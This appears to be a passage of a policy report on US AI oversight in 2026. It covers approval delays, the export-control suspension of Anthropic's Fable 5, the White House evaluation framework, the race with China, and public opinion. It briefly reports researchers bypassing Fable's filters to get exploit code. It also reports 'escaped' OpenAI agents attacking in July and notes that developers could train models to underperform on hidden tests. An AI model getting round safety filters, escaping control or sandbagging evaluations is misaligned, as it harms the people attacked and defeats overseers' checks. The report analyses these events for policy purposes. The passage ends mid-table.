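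The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would likewise leave most of the testing to others. Their verification organisations would at least be separate companies, whereas Boeing's checkers depended on Boeing for their careers. But a verifier can assess only the model it receives. If the developer later gives it new tools or more training, the approval may no longer mean much, as happened with MCAS. The law would have to make developers report such changes, and the government would need enough experts of its own to notice what verifiers miss, so delegation saves less money than it first appears to.

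### Data protection

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set duties for almost everyone who handles personal data, but it does not require companies to get approval. Economists have measured its effects unusually well.

- **Apps:** Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had driven out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half.
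- **Investment:** Jian Jia and colleagues found in 2021 that venture capital deals in the EU had fallen by roughly a quarter relative to the United States, at least in the short run.
- **Concentration:** Garrett Johnson and colleagues reported in 2023 that websites had quickly cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Total use of suppliers recovered by the end of 2018.

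These studies measure the costs but not the value of better privacy. Many of the lost apps had few users, although Janssen and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which new app will succeed. The comparison with AI law is strongest where the duties apply to small firms. Start-ups should suffer much less under California's and New York's AI laws, because those laws have revenue thresholds.

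### What AI laws have cost so far

Nobody seems to have published a reliable measure of what SB 53 costs developers. The cost is probably small compared with their revenue, because the largest companies already published safety frameworks and test results. METR's assessment of Anthropic went well beyond what the act requires and took METR's staff a little more than half a person-year, plus time from Anthropic's employees.

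Forecasts of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act cover high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, not frontier models as such. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects compliance to cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The Korean article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 a year. That would be about 15% of revenue for a system earning €200,000 a year, but only about 0.015% for one earning €200 million.

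Companies have not had to pay most of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Pinsent Masons, but legislators agreed to delay them. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records that members approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, such as lifts and toys. The European Commission said the delay would help ensure that technical standards were ready before companies had to comply.

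The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The same package did reduce some overlaps with product safety law and ban apps that make nude images of real people, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The postponement shows that legislators can set a start date long before anyone knows exactly how to comply, though it does not show how expensive the rules are. The SAFE draft's 18-month wait is partly a way to avoid setting the date too early.

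### When a delay pays for itself

A simple rule shows how the evidence fits together. Approval is worth its delay if

*reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > months of delay × benefit per month*

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a new model would bring the public $20 billion of benefit a month. A two-month delay costs $40 billion, so it is justified only if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. A ten-month delay, which is the FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug, costs $200 billion and must reduce that chance by at least 2 points. The figures are illustrative, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

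| Delay | Benefit lost | Reduction needed if the loss is $1 trillion | If it is $10 trillion | If it is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $9 billion | 0.9 points | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
| Two months | $40 billion | 4 points | 0.4 points | 0.04 points |
| Ten months | $200 billion | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |

The two sides disagree most about the chance of disaster, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate. If that chance is 1% and the tests catch half of the dangerous models, approval lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which justifies a wait of two and a half months. If it is 0.01%, the same tests justify a wait of less than a day.

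The size of the loss depends on the kind of disaster. In 2020, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion, so $10 trillion is a plausible figure for an engineered pandemic. For a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, however, a two-month delay would have to reduce the risk by 40 percentage points to be justified. Under this rule, the case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for models that could help make a virus than for those that are only good at hacking.

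Opponents would probably put the monthly benefit higher, because Chilson and Thierer think delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. Supporters would count only what the new model adds to the models people can already use, which may be worth much less than $20 billion. Anthropic's total revenue in August was running at about $5.4 billion a month, though customers presumably gain more from the models than they pay. A model that found a cure for a common cancer would be worth far more than either figure, and officials could not know that in advance.

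Governments have the most control over the length of the delay. If officials test a model while the developer is using it internally, approval may add only days, but an agency with too few staff could easily add months. The rule also leaves out products that companies never develop because approval is too expensive or uncertain, which accounted for most of the loss that Peltzman measured. If a small laboratory abandoned a model for that reason, a count of months lost would not include it.

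## The US release controls of 2026 as a test of state competence

Congress has never given the US government the power to license AI models, but in the summer of 2026 officials decided when the public could use the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. No Western government had come closer to trying out advance approval. Officials used an export-control letter and a private request, then wrote a framework that they kept secret.

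### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

The idea surfaced on 6 May, when Hassett made the remark about approving models like drugs and said the White House was studying an executive order, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration, and the order officials drafted was voluntary.

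On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some executives already in the air. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to the president since the previous evening, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, feared that voluntary reviews would become compulsory and give China an advantage. Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker".

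Accounts differ on how strict the order would have been. Early reports mentioned a formal government review, and Axios later reported infighting over how mandatory the programme should be. The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, made the programme voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days, and under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials may well have discussed a stricter version, but Trump did not have one before him on 21 May.

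He signed nearly the same text in private on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes. The order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with three steps:

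1. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running power grids or banks can repair their systems first.

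The order's text counts step 2's 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as many summaries say, so the public could wait longer. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, where the case for acting before release is strongest. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasted the classified threshold with the EU's public one.

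The ban on licensing in section 3(c) only stops officials from citing that section of the order as their authority to require a licence. It does not forbid them to require one under another law, and section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers. The White House gave a broader assurance in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, saying that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because overreach of that kind would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department acted under another law.

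### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both versions off for everybody.

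The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's filters and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so the government could have repeated the comparison.

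Dean Ball's account in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* is less flattering to Anthropic. He wrote that officials had first demanded that the company withdraw the model, and that it had not, for reasons that remain unclear.

The officials had a serious worry. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model that, by Anthropic's own description, was better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if Fable's safeguards were easy to get round, its risks could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. A halt of a day or two, while testers found out what the bypass unlocked, would have been easy to defend. But Fable was unavailable for more than 18 days. At the $20 billion a month assumed in the earlier example, the loss comes to about $12 billion,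 compared with less than $1.5 billion for two days. If Anthropic's comparison is right, hackers could get the same help from other models throughout, so the ban added almost no safety.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access. No earlier use of the military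 intelligence rule had covered every foreigner.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so a challenger cannot simply argue that the decision was unreasonable.

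On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer aim than fixing a filter.

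### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was suddenly becoming stricter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

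The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company released the model to the public the next day. The 13-day wait was short by the standards of drug or aircraft approval. If every review were this short, delay would be a weak objection to this kind of supervision.

A better objection is that the controls were unpredictable. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May. It was already on general sale, and Sacks had praised it as perhaps "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". Within two months, the same level of ability had become a reason to hold a model back, though no official had announced a change of policy.

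The framework due under the June order might have explained the policy. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In August an official told the press the framework was final, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed it was still unpublished.

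Some secrecy makes sense, because developers who could see the hacking tests could train their models to do badly on them. But that is no reason to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on that sharing for its tests of unreleased models.

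Since October the White House has become more closely involved with the testers. On 8 November the Associated Press said that staff of CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, were reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to do so. The story, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said this had raised concerns about the center's independence. The MONITOR Act, introduced in December, would make the power to withhold a release statutory.

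### Whether the testers could cope

CAISI is small for the job an approval law would give it. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Staff numbers matter as much as the budget, because each evaluation needs people who can draw out abilities that a model does not readily show.

CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since it signed its first agreements in August 2024. Neil Chilson has pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months, which is the same rate. So CAISI could perhaps evaluate every important American model, but it would have little time left for Chinese models or for repeat tests when a developer changes its safeguards. If each review took the full 90 days in the May draft, about six models would be waiting at any time. The final order's 30 days would reduce that to two, but only if the testers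 could finish that quickly.

Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would ease the shortage, but it would also make the examiners depend on a company they examine. The June order relies instead on the NSA, which has far more money and many hacking experts. Görgen objects that intelligence agencies work in secret by default, so outsiders could not check the NSA's evaluations as they can check the FDA's. The NSA is also an odd choice for judging whether a model would help someone make a biological virus, if the framework extends to that.

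However, a shortage of testers does not seem to explain what happened to Fable. The US government was one of several outside bodies that helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. CAISI's researchers later examined both the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick treated as inadequate in his letter.

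Ball thinks this happened because senior officials answered a technical question themselves. They had little time and little technical background to judge how serious a bypass was, and they already disliked the company. More money for CAISI would not have prevented that, because nothing required the officials to ask CAISI first.

### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration when it lost its models. The company had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage government systems.

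The courts have disagreed about whether these designations are lawful. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

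Nobody has shown that the export controls were retaliation too. It looks suspicious that OpenAI got a polite request while Anthropic got a worldwide ban on a Friday evening. Ball, who worked for this administration and is inclined to sympathise with it, thinks that political prejudice influenced the decision. But there are innocent explanations. OpenAI had been briefing officials for weeks about an unreleased model, which is much easier to hold back than one already in use, and Anthropic had reportedly turned down an informal request. Commerce also lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute went on.

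Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was legitimate. Under secret rules, an official could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. Developers can't tell either, so they have reason to act as if retaliation were likely. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

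### What the critics conclude

Several critics of the episode compared it with drug approval, including people who had warned in May against an FDA for AI. Chilson and Thierer's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Out of Control, likened the June directive to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk. Londoño, at the Cato Institute, still thinks formal approval is unsuitable for fast-moving AI, but notes that an agency acting under a statute must give public reasons that companies and scientists can challenge. The table sets out the differences.

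| | FDA refusal of a drug | June controls on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Listed in a statute about medicines | Broad export powers that do not mention AI models |
| Reasons | In writing and in detail | No specifics in the letter |
| Standard | Known before the company applies | None published |
| Timing | A target date for each review | No end date |
| Remedy | Appeals within the agency, then the courts | Private negotiation; very limited access to the courts |

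Ball had called the June order a licensing regime in disguise on the day Trump signed it. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, apparently not even the administration. This is worse for a developer than a strict rule, because a company that knows which test it must pass can prepare for it during training, whereas OpenAI could only hand over its model and wait.

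Chilson and Thierer predicted that companies would hold back new models for fear of sudden orders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same year, so the effect cannot have been very large. Chilson and Thierer also suspected that Anthropic might benefit most, because the government had established that it could demand a licence and Anthropic could offer its own approval scheme as a tidier replacement.

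Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who teach law at the Universities of Texas and Minnesota, had warned of something similar. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), published on 26 May after the cancelled ceremony, they argued that people who block modest, carefully written rules will get "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. The Fable directive came 17 days after that.

The prediction was good, but the cancellation probably made little difference. If Trump had signed on 21 May, the agencies would have had until 20 July to produce the framework, so it would not have existed when Amazon's report reached Washington in June. Sacks can also claim to have been partly right, since a voluntary scheme did become hard to refuse within weeks. But the department's power over Fable came from export law, and it would have had that power even if Sacks had blocked the order permanently.

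All these critics want Congress to legislate, and so does Anthropic, which on the evening of the ban repeated its call for a statutory power to block unsafe models. They disagree on what the statute should allow. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overrule the restriction. Ball would leave the technical judgements to private verifiers of the kind Clark and Hadfield proposed. Chilson and Thierer want clear standards and civilian control, but they oppose the general licensing that Anthropic's proposal would bring.

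### What a statute would have changed

Most of what went wrong in June was procedural. A law could require written reasons, a published standard, a deadline and a quick appeal, and the FDA does all of this and still refuses drugs. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against supervision without law than against supervision in general. It also weakens the case for leaving matters as they are, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to get permission even without a licensing law.

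"Without law" needs qualifying, though, because officials claimed authority under acts of Congress for both the export controls and the Pentagon's designations. Congress wrote those acts broadly and for other purposes, so officials could stretch them to cover a model or a contract dispute. A new AI statute that let the Commerce Department block any model it considered dangerous would have much the same fault. It might be worse, because it would apply to every release, whereas the department had to justify export controls on a model from scratch, as an emergency measure.

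Sceptics can also fairly say that the officials misjudged the evidence and that no statute makes people judge well, but a statute can specify what officials must find before they act. Suppose Congress had let officials suspend a model only if CAISI confirmed that a bypass gave users substantially more hacking ability than other public models did. Amazon's report would have gone to CAISI's testers first. If Anthropic's comparison was right, they would have found the same abilities in GPT-5.5 and Haiku, and Fable would have stayed online. The same rule would have let officials act within days if the bypass had exposed Mythos's full capabilities. It would work only if Congress also closed the export-control route, since officials who couldn't meet the stricter test could otherwise send another letter like Lutnick's.

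## Whether supervision at home hands the lead to China

David Sacks opposed the cancelled May order partly because he feared it would help China. Loesel recalls that Trump gave the same reason for revoking Biden's order in 2025. They argue that rules slow American developers and let Chinese developers overtake them, which makes the world less safe and less free. This race argument is probably the administration's most common objection to supervision.

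The argument has four premises: that supervision causes serious delay, that the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter, that China does not supervise its own developers, and that losing the lead would be worse than the risks supervision reduces.

### Delay to releases and delay to research

Delaying a model's release affects a race much less than slowing research does. Suppose Chinese developers match each American model seven months after it comes out. If officials hold every American model for a month, and its developer works on the next one in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would instead shorten the seven-month lead by 1.2 months every year, ending it in just under six years. A rule that halved the pace of research would let China catch up in 14 months.

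Most existing and proposed American rules concern disclosure or release. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days, and the June order allows for 30. The race argument is weak against such rules if the agency has enough staff to work quickly. A ten-month review like the FDA's would use up the whole lead. The argument is much stronger against the limits on automated research that the SAFE draft would allow, and against the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

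Amodei seems to take a similar position. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but on 6 December he said that the American industry should not pause development unless China did too, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

### How large the lead is

In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to NIST. In 41 tasks that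 involved exploiting software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new cyber ranges. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest range.

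The table compares this result with earlier estimates from the research group Epoch AI, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, AISI's July analysis as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate by | What it compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
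|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on a broad index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 (The Decoder) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five subjects | 8 months |
| DeepSeek (CFR) | Its own V4 | 3–6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 (Import AI) | Leading open-weight models, on hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
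| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on hacking | About 4½ months, or 5 until the weights came out |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures compare test scores, and a few points near the top of a test can represent months of work.

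All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. CFR suggested that the real gap might be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up their research. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled supports this, though nobody has measured the same thing inside a Chinese company. The best estimate of the lead is still four to eight months, so a one-month review would use up only part of it, while a ten-month review would last longer than the lead itself.

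American models may also help their competitors. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" from Anthropic, or training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's. If this is true, delaying an American release would also delay the Chinese model trained on it, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the review.

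### What China supervises

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does in several respects. Companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion, and the security assessments introduced in 2023 have become a form of licensing for generative AI offered to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company tests its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The first group of risks, under "core socialist values", includes threats to the political system and national unity. Others concern discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights.

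Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement of the labelling rules in 2026 and new rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI over labelling.

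None of this does much to limit dangerous capabilities. A model could pass every political test and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so the rules do not cover internal use, and they are not designed to control weights published for foreigners.

Chinese officials do worry about such capabilities. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this concern through official documents:

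- A safety framework of September 2024 said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power.
- The 2025 version added that its intelligence might suddenly "leap" first.
- In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.
- In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

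Mills reports that a third version of the framework, from September 2026, covers agents and open-source models. However, these frameworks are mostly guidance, and China has no known equivalent of the government evaluators that the SAFE draft would place inside companies.

The closest thing China has to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities is a draft export control of October 2026, which the commerce ministry explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export AI technology that helps find software flaws. It would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). But companies that publish a model openly would get their licence automatically, and foreigners could still use restricted models over the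 internet. So the draft would probably not stop Moonshot from publishing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the limit with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Chinese developers have begun to set their own limits on what they release. Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). MiniMax, another start-up, found that its M4 model could attack the company's own infrastructure, and left some abilities out of the public version. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma, who reported the last two cases, writes for the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in making Chinese companies look responsible. Still, these companies are accepting some delay, which is evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers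 never slow down.

China does supervise AI, but it is strict about content and loose about dangerous capabilities. An American licensing law for frontier models would therefore put a burden on American developers that their Chinese competitors do not yet bear.

### What a lead is worth

Defenders of the race argument fear that the Chinese government would use the best AI for war, espionage and censorship. Even a short lead could matter if AI greatly accelerates its own development. If progress doubled in speed, a seven-month lead would contain as much progress as 14 months did before.

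But developers are also most likely to lose control of a model in that situation, and a model that escaped from an American company could do as much harm as one that escaped from a Chinese company. Anyone who values the lead because they expect rapid self-improvement therefore has a strong reason to want officials to watch that research. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have less reason to fear losing either the lead or control of a model. It is hard to believe both that a few months could decide the balance of world power and that the technology is too ordinary to need supervision.

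Supporters of supervision reply that the United States can use part of its lead to work on safety. No company can easily do this alone, because an American rival would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. A rule that applied to all American developers would let them use three months of a seven-month lead for safety and remain four months ahead of China.

This works only if nobody steals the models, because a thief who copied the weights of an unreleased American model would erase the lead at once. Companies promised in 2023 to protect their weights, but they did less to show they had kept that promise than any of the others they made that year. A legal duty to protect weights would make the public safer and preserve the lead, so people who make the race argument should welcome it.

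### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A company's supply of chips limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Withholding chips may be a better way to stay ahead of China than exempting American companies from safety rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But Trump weakened the controls in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. It is difficult to defend those sales and also argue that a 30-day review would endanger the American lead.

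The evidence that the controls work is thin, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. China has stayed an average of seven months behind while they have been in force. Chinese companies have learned to use computing power more efficiently, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) links the controls to these companies' turn towards open models. In March a US congressional commission warned that the controls do little to stop China from using open models to gather valuable data in its factories, according to longform.social's *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026). A Lawfare article argues that tighter controls make Chinese firms more dependent on their government for resources, and so more willing to pursue its goals.

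These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls can stop China from catching up. But the controls may still have some effect, since a company that gets by with fewer chips could presumably do more with extra ones.

### Models downloaded from abroad

American law has little power over a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download. If the MONITOR Act had been law in June and the regulator had refused to approve Mythos 5, by November a hacker could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well in the British tests.

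A refusal would therefore have gained about five months. That is useful if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems, ideally with help from the blocked model, as Anthropic's trusted partners did with Mythos. It is much less useful against a model that helps people make viruses, because five months is rarely enough to prepare for a pandemic.

Congress could try to keep Chinese models out of the country, which Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* describes as one of the main choices facing Washington. But criminals could ignore a ban that law-abiding companies would follow. It would also hurt people defending against cyberattacks. AsiaOne reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents in July, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

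Rules for data centres might achieve more, at least for now. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Most criminals would have to rent that equipment, and the law could require the companies renting it out to check their customers. Smaller models will eventually reach the same ability, though, and foreign data centres would not have to follow American rules.

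Foreign law can influence Chinese developers who want foreign customers. DeepSeek's new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. The overlap may be a coincidence, but the EU's AI Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

The availability of foreign models mainly weakens the case for blocking releases. Supervision inside American companies would still be useful, because an inspector who stopped an American model from escaping during a test would prevent that accident even if people could download Chinese models.

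### An agreement with China

Only China can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so a lasting solution would need its cooperation. The American and Chinese governments share some interests. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that American models such as Mythos could endanger Chinese infrastructure, and the commerce ministry worries about terrorists or criminals obtaining AI that writes malicious code. The two countries have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could add common principles, and in July 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

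None of these yet requires anyone to withhold a dangerous model. Beijing also has reasons to keep publishing models, since open ones win users around the world. The consultancy Trivium China describes Beijing as balancing competitiveness against security and control. Ma quotes a Chinese academic who accuses Americans of using safety as an excuse to keep their dominance, and Sacks makes a similar accusation against Anthropic.

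A promise not to publish models above an agreed level of hacking ability would be fairly easy to check. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American open-weight model. A promise to limit automated research would be much harder to check, because each country would need to know what the other's companies were doing with unreleased models.

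## What the public wants from AI oversight

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Polls from that month suggest that most Americans would accept some risk to that lead, although many of them distrust the officials who would oversee AI.

News reports on public opinion about AI oversight often merge four questions: whether people think AI has too few rules, whether they want models tested before release, whether they want development slowed or stopped, and whether they trust the government to supervise it. A voter can want tests but no slowdown, or want strict rules but doubt that officials would enforce them fairly.

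### How fast AI should develop

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The table adds a sixth, from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The sponsors are news organisations, a university and research centres, and none of them campaigns for or against AI regulation.

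| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question, shortened | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
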